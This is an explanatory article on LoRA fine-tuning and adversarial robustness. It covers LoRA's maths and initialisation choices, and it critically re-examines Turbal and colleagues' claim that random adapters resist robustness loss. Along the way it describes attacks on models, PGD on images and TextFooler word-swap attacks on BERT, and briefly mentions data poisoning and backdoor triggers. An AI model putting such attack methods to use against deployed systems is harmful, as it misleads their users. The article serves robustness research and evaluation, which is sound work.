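# LoRA and adversarial robustness: randomly initialised adapters compared with full fine-tuning

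## What are LoRA, full fine-tuning and adversarial robustness?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a trained neural network to a new task by training a small set of added weights and leaving the existing ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning, the older method, can change any of the network's existing weights. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail.

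People usually judge an adapted model by its accuracy. Models adapted with LoRA and with full fine-tuning are often about equally accurate, but that does not mean they are equally hard to attack. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, found that an extra round of training on a related task often made language models easier to attack. Results were mixed for the large models, which they had adapted with LoRA. They suggested that this was partly because a LoRA adapter starts from random values, so it holds no earlier knowledge for training to destroy.

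### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. For each batch of examples, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would raise the loss, and moves each weight in the opposite direction.

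Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive round of training, and it uses a very large, general dataset. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a vision model pretrained on 14 million images in 21,843 classes. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights (the base weights) and continues training on a smaller dataset for one task, such as telling bird species apart. For classification, the practitioner normally also gives the network a new last layer. This classification head turns the network's features into class scores, and it usually starts from random values whichever method trains the rest of the network.

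Full fine-tuning is simple but needs a lot of memory. The program has to store the weights, a gradient for each weight, and the running statistics that common optimisers keep for each weight they update. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give a rule of thumb of about 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 128 GB, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Their survey describes LoRA as the standard way to reduce this memory use.

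### The LoRA update

Most of the weights in a modern network are in layers that multiply a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W0 to produce the output h = W0x. Full fine-tuning changes W0 to W0 + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same size.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the Microsoft paper that introduced the method, guessed that a new task needs a much simpler ΔW than that. They froze W0 and built the change out of two thin matrices, A and B:

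h = W0x + (α/r)BAx

If the layer takes in k numbers and outputs d, then W0 has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. Reading the formula from right to left, A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them to d, the factor α/r scales the result, and the layer adds it to the output of the frozen weights. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the update can have, however long the training runs. At rank 1, for example, every input shifts the layer's output along the same line, by a larger or smaller amount. The constant α sets the strength of the update. Hu and colleagues set it to the first r they tried and did not tune it. Dividing by r reduces the retuning needed when the rank changes. They initialised A randomly and B to zero, so the adapter adds nothing at first.

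BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model often used in robustness experiments, has layers 768 units wide. A 768 by 768 matrix in the model has 589,824 weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 8, LoRA's A and B matrices have 8 × 768 = 6,144 parameters each, so LoRA trains 12,288 parameters, about 2% of the original number. For a square matrix of width d, the share at rank r is 2r/d, so at a fixed rank it shrinks as models get wider. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has layers 12,288 units wide (coincidentally the same number as above). For a square matrix of that width, LoRA at rank 4 trains one parameter for every 1,536 frozen weights.

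LoRA can be applied to only part of a network. Hu and colleagues applied it only to matrices in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate one position in the input to another, and froze the rest; later users choose which layers to adapt. If LoRA is applied to every weight matrix, the bias terms are also trained, and the rank is raised to that of the original matrices, it can express roughly what full fine-tuning can. Each LoRA result therefore applies to a particular rank and choice of layers.

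LoRA is popular because it saves memory and storage. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the optimiser stores no statistics for frozen weights. With rank 4 on two of the attention matrices, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred adapted versions of the model take about 354 GB of storage instead of about 35 TB. An operator can keep one copy of the base model in memory and swap adapters in and out, or merge an adapter by adding the scaled BA into W0, after which the model runs as fast as the original. After merging, however, one batch can no longer easily mix requests that need different adapters.

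LoRA loses little accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Hu and colleagues report an average of 87.2 for LoRA on the model RoBERTa-base, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. They took the full fine-tuning figure from earlier work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library, reports a 2025 finding from Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

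### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on a new task can damage its performance on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment, Turbal and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and finally tested it on all three again. Accuracy had dropped from 78.1% to 69.9% on hate speech and from 69.5% to 62.4% on political bias, but had hardly changed on gender bias, the last task it was trained on.

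Forgetting refers to a change in behaviour. A network can forget a task even if it still contains a copy of every old weight, and its weights can change a lot without it losing any ability. Forgetting a task is also different from becoming easier to attack. Overwritten weights, lost abilities and reduced robustness may well occur together, but each needs its own measurement.

### Adversarial examples in images

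An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model makes a mistake. With images, the attacker adds small amounts to the pixel values. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines in advance which changes are allowed. In its experiments, no pixel value may change by more than a bound ε. The attacker looks for the allowed change δ that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the model's weights, x is the image and y is its correct label.

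Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for that change. It borrows the machinery of training but holds the weights still and adjusts the image:

x_next = Π[x_now + η · sign(∇L)]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each pixel moves by a small step η in whichever direction raises the loss, and Π brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker repeats this a fixed number of times. In their tests of fine-tuned vision models, Li and colleagues set ε to 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, and took 15 steps of a quarter of a level each. Without Π, a pixel could have moved by almost four levels.

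A failed PGD attack does not prove that an image is safe. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD's fixed step size may suit one model and not another. They also showed that when a model is nearly certain of its answer, the gradient of PGD's standard loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. A comparison of training methods can therefore mislead, because two equally fragile models can get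 different scores if one is more confident.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported; for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has since become a standard one. The robust accuracy measured by any such attack is still an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause errors that this one did not.

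### Adversarial examples in text

Attacks on text swap whole words or characters, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 1/255 the way a pixel can. The attacker therefore has to argue that the meaning survived. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. It first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the prediction changes. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and drops any that are a different part of speech or that, according to a separate language model, change the sentence's meaning too much. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

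In one TextFooler example, a review complains of characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. Changing these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully" reversed the classifier's prediction. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing 6.1% of the words on average.

Studies disagree on how many of those swaps readers would accept. Jin and colleagues had judges compare original and altered sentences, and the average similarity was 0.91 out of 1 for short film reviews. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked raters about the replaced words themselves, and the raters mostly disagreed that the meaning was the same. Even with the surrounding text in view, only about a quarter of TextFooler's swaps scored above "somewhat agree".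 Since an attack normally needs several swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimated that around 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve the meaning throughout. The estimate wrongly assumes that the swaps are independent, but the researchers think this makes it err on the high side. Researchers can still use TextFooler to rank two models by how easily word swaps change their predictions, but its raw success rates probably overstate how often a model fails on altered text that a person would read the same way as the original.

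### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, or accuracy under attack, is the share it still classifies correctly when the attacker has had a try at each. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the inputs the model got right to begin with, and gives the share of those that the attack turned into errors. The three are tied together:

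robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Robust accuracy can therefore go up while a model becomes easier to attack. Turbal and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2-medium, a language model of 345 million parameters, show this. After fine-tuning on gender bias alone, the model classified 743 of every 1,000 test texts correctly. The attacks overturned about 335 of these, an ASR of 45.2%, and 408 survived. When the model had first trained on another kind of bias, it classified 806 correctly. The attacks overturned about 396 of these, an ASR of 49.1%, and 410 survived. The second model's robust accuracy was very slightly higher because its gain in clean accuracy offset the greater share of correct answers lost to attacks. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning therefore needs both robust accuracy and ASR, or at least one of them alongside clean accuracy.

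Definitions also vary between papers. Hauser and colleagues divide successful attacks by attempted attacks, which gives the same number only if the attacker skips inputs the model already misclassifies.

### Attacks on training data, and shifts without an attacker

PGD and TextFooler both attack a model that has already been trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such attacks evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training process, often by adding altered examples to the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a patch of pixels, and later puts that trigger into an input to the trained model. For backdoors, ASR instead means the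 share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. A method that does well against evasion may do badly against poisoning, because poisoning lets the attacker control part of what the model learns, whereas evasion exploits what it learned from unaltered data.

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute gradients, which PGD requires. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs, which is enough for TextFooler and Square Attack.

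A model can also fail without an attacker, when its inputs differ from its training data. For example, a classifier trained only on photographs may misclassify sketches of the same objects. Papers often call resistance to this kind of failure "robustness" too, but the two kinds of robustness don't always change together. In experiments on vision models by Li and colleagues, accuracy on unfamiliar image styles rose and fell with ordinary accuracy, whereas resistance to PGD rose early in fine-tuning and then fell while ordinary accuracy held up.

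## What is random in a LoRA adapter when training begins?

Because B starts at zero, a new LoRA adapter leaves the network's outputs unchanged, whatever the random values in A. Once training begins, those values determine which inputs the first training step can respond to.

### The default start

Hu and colleagues' released code draws A from a Kaiming uniform distribution, and Hugging Face's PEFT library, a popular toolkit for LoRA, does the same by default. According to He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, each entry of A is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the layer. The variance is 1/(3k). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, give the same variance for the standard implementations and argue that it affects how easily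 an attacker can plant a backdoor.

In a BERT-base layer with k = 768 inputs, the entries of A lie within ±1/√k, or about ±0.036, and have a standard deviation of about 0.021. Scaling the range by 1/√k keeps the r numbers in Ax at roughly the same size however wide the layer is.

A and B can't both start at zero. The gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor, so both gradients would be zero and gradient descent would never change either matrix. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) describe this starting point as a saddle point in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*.

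### The first training step

Write s for the scaling factor α/r, so that the layer's output is h = W0x + sBAx. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, a column of d numbers. The chain rule then gives:

gradient for B = s g xᵀAᵀ

gradient for A = s Bᵀg xᵀ

At the first step B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero and A stays where it is. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves B from zero to −ηs g xᵀAᵀ. Multiplying the new B by s and by A gives the change in the layer's weights, which we can set beside the change that full fine-tuning would make:

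LoRA: ΔW = −ηs² g xᵀAᵀA

Full fine-tuning: ΔW = −η g xᵀ

Apart from the constant s², the difference is the factor AᵀA, a k by k matrix whose rank is at most r. Liang and colleagues find the same factor by comparing the gradients that two inputs produce in a very wide network. LoRA's formula has AᵀA where the formula for full fine-tuning has the identity matrix.

The first LoRA step therefore depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax. The table shows an example in which a layer with two inputs and one output has a rank-1 adapter, trained for one step on the input (1, 0) with s = 1, η = 0.1 and g = 1. It gives the change in the layer's output on that input and on another one, for two possible draws of A.

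| Input | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, A = (0.6, 0.3) | LoRA, A = (0.1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training input | −0.100 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| (0, 1), not in training | 0 | −0.018 | −0.006 |

With the first draw, Ax is 0.6, B becomes −0.06, and the weights change by (−0.036, −0.018), whereas full fine-tuning changes them by (−0.1, 0). LoRA therefore changes the output on the training input less, and it also changes the output on an input orthogonal to it. With the second draw, the step is 36 times weaker on the training input, and its effect on the other input is larger. For some training inputs, LoRA takes no step at all. If the training input had been (1, −2), the first draw would have given Ax = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so B would have stayed at zero, while full fine-tuning would have changed the output on that input by −0.5.

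In a real layer, nearly all directions are like (1, −2). According to *LoRA-FA*, a 2023 paper on a version of LoRA that never trains A, a random r-dimensional subspace captures on average r/k of any given gradient, measured by squared length. At rank 8 in a layer of width 768, that is about 1%. Averaged over many draws of A, the LoRA step points the same way as the full fine-tuning step, because AᵀA averages to the identity matrix times r/(3k), but a single training run uses only one draw. For the same layer with s = 1, the average first LoRA step is 288 times smaller than the full fine-tuning step at an equal learning rate.

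Most LoRA training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient entry so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. This changes the length of the step and how B divides it among the r rows of A, but each row of the weight change is still a linear combination of those rows, since A has not yet changed.

### How A begins to move

After the first step, B is no longer zero, so A receives a gradient too. In the example with A = (0.6, 0.3), B is now −0.06. If g is still about 1, the second step of plain gradient descent moves the first entry of A from 0.6 to 0.606, while B doubles to −0.12.

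Under Adam, A moves about as fast as B, but its starting values are much larger than one step. At a learning rate of 0.0002, an entry of A in a BERT-base layer would need about 100 steps in the same direction to move by one standard deviation of its starting distribution. Changes to A also have little effect at first because the layer multiplies A by B, which is still small. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, calls this an implicit learning-rate schedule, in which the effective learning rate changes as B grows, so short and long training runs behave differently.

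Training A apparently matters little for final accuracy. *LoRA-DA* (2025), a paper on choosing LoRA's initial weights from data, reports that a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues froze the random A and found little effect.

In *HRP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified problem in which the adapter must reproduce a particular weight change M and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. They proved that if A stays frozen at its random start, the expected share of the initial loss that remains after training is (k − r)/k. With k = 768 and r = 8, that is 99%, even if M has rank 8, so a well-chosen adapter could match it exactly. They also proved that ordinary LoRA, which trains A as well, stays close to the frozen version early in training, and concluded that it too tends to end at a somewhat arbitrary low-rank solution.

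The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning has many good solutions. Any weight change that lowers the loss would then do, not just one particular M, and a random set of directions may well contain such a change. Two adapters with the same accuracy could therefore have changed the network in quite different ways, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that they will respond alike to an attack.

### Why A is random and B is zero

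Starting with a random B and a zero A would also make BA zero. The original LoRA paper did not compare the two options, according to He and colleagues. Hayou and colleagues compared them in 2024 and found that the usual choice, a random A and a zero B, allows larger learning rates.

The largest stable learning rate falls faster with layer width k when B starts random than when it starts at zero. Adam moves each entry of A by about η, the learning rate. Each number in Ax is a sum of k terms, and the changes to those terms tend to reinforce each other because they all follow the gradient, so Ax can shift by about ηk. If B starts random, its entries are already of ordinary size, so the output also shifts by about ηk, and η has to shrink in proportion to 1/k to keep training stable. If B starts at zero, its entries are only about η, so the output shifts by about η²k, and η has to shrink only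 in proportion to 1/√k. Making the layer four times wider therefore quarters the largest stable learning rate if B starts random, but only halves it if B starts at zero.

Both options have drawbacks. With a random A and a high learning rate, the intermediate values Ax can grow very large even though the output stays bounded. With a random B, the learning rate has to be so low in a wide layer that B hardly moves from its starting values. Hayou and colleagues derived these results for one adapted layer and one training example, in the limit of infinite width, so they also tested them on real models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at rank 8 on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best accuracy was 90.69% with a random A and 89.47% with a random B, and the best learning rate was eight times higher with a random A. On QNLI, an easier task, a random A was again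 more accurate, but the same learning rate was best for both.

### Starting both matrices away from zero

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, questioned whether either matrix should start at zero. While B is close to zero, its size and the changes in A both scale with the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the effect of A's changes on the output to about a quarter. If B also starts with random values, halving the rate only halves that effect. In their experiments with the language model T5-Base on four GLUE tasks, random values in both matrices raised accuracy by up to 10% at low learning rates and by about 1% near the best rate.

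If both matrices are random, BA is not zero, and the adapter would add noise to the pretrained network before training starts. Subtracting the initial sBA from W0 prevents this. Li, Luo and colleagues did this by default, then tried leaving it out. They saw no clear difference in final accuracy as long as the random values were not too large, but accuracy dropped markedly once the values' standard deviation reached about eight times that of the Kaiming default. Matching the pretrained model exactly at step zero is therefore convenient, particularly when several adapters share one base model, but accuracy doesn't seem to depend on it.

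### Starts built from the base weights

Another family of methods fills the adapter with something taken from the pretrained network. The best known is PiSSA, which Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, introduced as a way to speed up training. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by strength:

W0 = USVᵀ

The columns of U and V give the output and input directions of the pieces, and the diagonal matrix S gives their strengths, called singular values. PiSSA puts the r strongest pieces into the adapter and freezes the rest:

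B = U_r S_r^½, A = S_r^½ V_rᵀ, W_res = W0 − BA

The subscript r means the first r pieces, and Meng and colleagues set α = r so that s = 1. Since W_res + BA = W0, the network's outputs are again unchanged at the start, but part of the pretrained matrix is now in the adapter. Suppose W0 is a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. At rank 1, PiSSA moves the 3 into the adapter and freezes only the 1. Deleting the adapter would then remove the 3 from the network, whereas deleting a default adapter always restores W0. From the first training step, PiSSA also directly changes the strongest part of the pretrained matrix.

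Several later methods follow the same pattern with different material, as He and colleagues' survey and the PEFT documentation describe.

| Start | A | B | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default LoRA | random | zero | W0 |
| PiSSA | strongest pieces of W0 | strongest pieces of W0 | W0 − sBA |
| MiLoRA | weakest pieces of W0 | weakest pieces of W0 | W0 − sBA |
| LoRA-GA | main input directions of the new task's gradient | further output directions of that gradient | W0 − sBA |
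| MiCA | zero | output directions of the weakest pieces of W0, never trained | W0 |

LoRA-GA sets its initial directions so that the first training step is as close to that of full fine-tuning as the rank allows. MiLoRA and MiCA use weak components of the pretrained weights to preserve the network's main abilities. A study with "LoRA" in its title therefore may not use random initialisation, and arguments that rely on random initialisation apply only to the versions that use it.

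Building A from the base weights can also reduce accuracy. *LoRA-FA* compared a frozen random A with a frozen PiSSA-style A, using Llama3-8B at rank 128. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 75.6% with the random A and 70.2% with the PiSSA-style one. If the new task needs directions outside the strongest components of W0, a frozen PiSSA-style A always misses them, while a random A captures at least a little of nearly any direction.

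### Does the start still matter once the learning rate is tuned?

Meng and colleagues reported large gains for PiSSA. With Mistral-7B, PiSSA reached 72.86% accuracy on GSM8K, against 67.70% for default LoRA. They trained both at the same learning rate, 0.00002, which probably made the comparison unfair. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared default LoRA with nine variants and searched for the best learning rate for each. On most of the models and tasks they tried, the methods' best results were within 1–2 percentage points of each other.

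One of their experiments shows how the choice of learning rate can create a gap. They trained the small language model Gemma-3-1B on maths problems at several rates. At Meng and colleagues' rate and batch size, PiSSA reached 11.80% and default LoRA 6.95%. At the best rate for each, PiSSA reached 20.65% and LoRA 20.32%. Lee and colleagues traced LoRA's need for a higher rate to curvature, meaning how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, the curvature at PiSSA's start was about ten times that at the default start, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. Of 64 earlier LoRA papers they examined, 46 had used a fixed learning rate.

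In more than 3,000 runs on language and image tasks, He and colleagues similarly found that default LoRA, with suitable settings, matched or beat most of the 20 variants they tested. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) explains that the initialisation, scaling factor, rank and learning rate jointly set the size of the update, so a learning rate tuned for one initialisation can be wrong for another. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that, because of the random values in A, training is stable only above a minimum learning rate.

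The choice of initialisation can still matter. Lee and colleagues mention that LoRA-One, which uses gradients to set the adapter's starting values, beat LoRA by about 2% in a study that searched widely over learning rates. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model earns a reward when a program confirms its answer, initialisation can determine whether training works at all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, found that training collapsed with PiSSA and MiLoRA in this setting, although lowering the learning rate during training could help.

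All of these studies judged initialisations mainly by how well the model learned the new task. Lee and colleagues say that some initialisations may have other advantages, such as less forgetting, and that their results may not carry over to encoder models like BERT or to vision transformers. Many robustness experiments use these models. Two initialisations that give equal accuracy may not be equally robust.

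### Variation between random seeds

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random values. Changing the seed changes A and usually also the order of training examples, so differences between runs with different seeds may not be due to A alone.

Accuracy can vary widely between seeds at low ranks. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model to turn questions into database queries, with three seeds per setting. At rank 2, accuracy was 38.6%, 27.8% and 27.6%, a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The standard deviation was 4.2 points at rank 8 and 0.8 under full fine-tuning. The LoRA models were also much less accurate on average, at 31.3% for rank 2 and 49.1% for rank 8, compared with 70.3% for full fine-tuning, so part of the spread may come from too little training. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) found almost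 no spread on MNLI, with standard deviations between 0.07 and 0.14 points over three runs at each rank.

Tuning may account for much of the disagreement. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to recognise unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds each for LoRA and full fine-tuning. With learning rates fixed in advance, the two methods' standard deviations differed fivefold, and on an encoder model 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. With learning rates chosen by a search, every LoRA run was within one point of the full fine-tuning median. Either effect could easily look like a difference between the methods in a robustness comparison that uses one seed and one shared learning rate.

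### The classification head is random too

The new classification head starts with random weights under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the first class scores are arbitrary, even though the network computes them from unchanged pretrained features. Practitioners generally train the whole head alongside the adapter. The main example in the PEFT documentation does this and has 667,493 trainable parameters. That total fits rank-16 adapters on two attention matrices in each of 12 layers of width 768, plus a head for 101 classes. The head would then have 77,669 of the parameters, or about 12%.

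The head's random values also affect the rest of the network through g, because the gradient passes backwards through the head to reach earlier layers. Full fine-tuning therefore involves randomness too, and early gradients from a random head can damage useful pretrained features. In a LoRA classifier, the first step depends on both the random head, which affects which way the layer's output moves, and the random matrix A, which determines which inputs move it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* gave LoRA and full fine-tuning the same initialisation and batch order for each seed, which keeps a lucky or unlucky head from favouring one of them.

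## Does a random start leave the adapter with nothing to forget?

A new LoRA adapter contains nothing that the network has learned, and LoRA freezes the rest of the network. Turbal and colleagues reasoned that the adapter therefore has no earlier information for training on a new task to distort or erase, so catastrophic forgetting "may not contribute significantly" to their LoRA models' loss of robustness in this setting. They thought that LoRA models could still become easier to attack for other reasons, such as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on superficial patterns that happen to predict the labels.

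Turbal and colleagues made the argument in a few sentences of a short paper, which they presented as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. They offered it as a possible reason for mixed results but did not test it. A test would have to measure what the LoRA models forgot, and they measured forgetting only in fully fine-tuned models.

### The experiment

Turbal and colleagues used three datasets from MBIB, a benchmark for detecting media bias. The datasets cover hate speech, political bias and gender bias, and each contains equal numbers of biased and unbiased texts, which the model has to tell apart. From each dataset they drew 12,000 texts for a first stage of training, 600 for a target stage, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

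The baseline models trained only on the 600 target texts. The transfer models first trained for one pass on the 12,000 texts of a different dataset, then on the same 600. The target stage lasted up to six passes, and Turbal and colleagues kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

They attacked every model with TextFooler and A2T. Both swap words for near-synonyms, but A2T uses the model's gradients to decide which words matter most. A2T needs less computation and is usually weaker. On gender bias, it overturned 16.4% of the baseline GPT-2's correct answers, compared with 63.0% for TextFooler.

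Turbal and colleagues fully fine-tuned seven models with 110 million to 762 million parameters: two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa and the three smaller sizes of GPT-2. They used LoRA for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Google's Gemma 2B (2 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion), because fully fine-tuning models that large takes a lot of computing power. They don't give the rank or say which layers they adapted. They chose a separate learning rate for each model, from 0.000005 to 0.0004.

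There are three target datasets, two possible first stages for each and two attacks, so every model gives 12 comparisons between a transfer model and its baseline.

### Mixed results for the LoRA models

On political bias, the extra stage made two of the LoRA models harder to attack. Averaged over both attacks and both first stages, Phi-2's ASR fell from 59.1% to 51.3% and Gemma's from 67.7% to 58.7%, both relative drops of about 13%. On hate speech, the same two models became easier to attack. Gemma's ASR rose from 42.6% to 49.9%, a relative rise of 17%, and Phi-2's rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. GPT-2 XL became somewhat easier to attack on all three datasets.

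Turbal and colleagues report changes in ASR in relative terms, which makes a rise from a low baseline look large. The largest change they report, 82% for the smallest GPT-2 under A2T, is a rise from 16.4% to 29.8%. Their text also mistakenly gives GPT-2 a 20.4% rise in ASR on hate speech. In their table, that figure is for gender bias, and the rise on hate speech is 1.9%.

They also list how often ASR rose for each model. In total, it rose in 21 of the 36 LoRA comparisons (58%) and in 67 of the 84 full fine-tuning comparisons (80%). LoRA's lower rate may be due to model size, because they trained no model both ways and even the smallest LoRA model had about twice as many parameters as the largest fully fine-tuned one. The table below splits the counts by model size, using the raw results in their appendix. The last column gives the average change in ASR in percentage points.

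| Models | Method | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech | All | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (110–125 million) | full | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 33 of 36 | +6.3 |
| GPT-2-medium (345 million) | full | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 11 of 12 | +4.8 |
| GPT-2-large, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large (340–762 million) | full | 5 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 23 of 36 | +2.1 |
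| GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 (1.5–2.7 billion) | LoRA | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 36 | +0.7 |

Among the fully fine-tuned models, ASR rose in 33 of 36 comparisons for the smallest model of each family but in only 23 of 36 for the largest (25 of 36 for the three largest models regardless of family). The LoRA models had a similar result to the largest models, with ASR rising in 21 of 36. Size therefore explains the gap about as well as LoRA does, and Turbal and colleagues themselves conclude that larger models resist the effect better.

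LoRA's remaining advantage comes only from the political bias dataset. On gender bias and hate speech, ASR rose slightly more often for the LoRA models than for the largest fully fine-tuned ones, and by more on average (3.5 points against 1.0). If an empty adapter protected a model by leaving it nothing to forget, the protection should presumably appear on all three datasets.

The drops on political bias may also be partly luck. Before any transfer, Gemma and Phi-2 had higher average ASRs on that dataset than any other baseline in the study. If a baseline's ASR is unusually high by chance, almost any second model will look like an improvement, and each baseline here is used in four comparisons. Even after its drop, Gemma's ASR of 58.7% was higher than that of any fully fine-tuned model on any dataset. The 36 LoRA comparisons rest on only nine baselines and 18 transfer models, and Turbal and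 colleagues don't report how much the results vary across random seeds. With at most 1,000 test texts, sampling alone can shift a measured ASR by a couple of points, and 11 of the 36 changes were smaller than 2.5 points.

The GPT-2 models allow the closest to a controlled comparison because they differ mainly in size. ASR rose in 6 of 12 comparisons for GPT-2-large, which had full fine-tuning, and in 9 of 12 for GPT-2 XL, which had LoRA. The average rise was 0.6 points for GPT-2-large and 2.6 points for GPT-2 XL. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that LoRA gave no protection.

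### What became of the adapter after the first stage?

The adapter is random only at the start of the first stage. The argument works only if the adapter holds no earlier knowledge during transfer, which also involves a second stage. Turbal and colleagues do not say what they did with the adapter between the stages. They could have kept training it, merged it into the base weights and started a new one, or discarded it.

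If the target stage continued training the same adapter, A and B would already contain whatever the first stage's 12,000 texts taught the model. Training would change those same numbers and could overwrite them, just as full fine-tuning overwrites base weights.

Merging moves the first stage's lessons out of reach of direct overwriting, but not out of danger. Write A1 and B1 for the adapter after the first stage and s for the scaling factor. Merging gives new base weights W1 = W0 + sB1A1. A fresh adapter, with a random A2 and a zero B2, then trains on top of them:

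W2 = W0 + sB1A1 + sB2A2

The model can still forget what it learned in the first stage, even though the new adapter is empty when the target stage begins. If B2A2 reaches −B1A1 during training, the two additions cancel and the model returns to W0, losing what it learned in the first stage. An adapter with the same rank as the earlier one can always represent that cancellation exactly. Training would hardly ever cancel the earlier adapter completely, but partial cancellation can be enough to lose a skill.

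If they discarded the first-stage adapter, the target stage started from W0, as the baseline did. The model then had nothing from the first stage to forget or transfer, and it should have differed from the baseline only by chance. The only possible exception is the classification head. All three datasets have the same two classes, so the head could have carried over from the first stage, and because training changes it freely, forgetting could have happened there.

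Some of the measured differences look too large to be due to chance. For instance, A2T's success rate against Gemma on gender bias was 36.2% for the baseline and 51.6% after a first stage on political bias. Turbal and colleagues therefore probably kept the adapter or merged it, and either way the model had something to forget when the target stage began.

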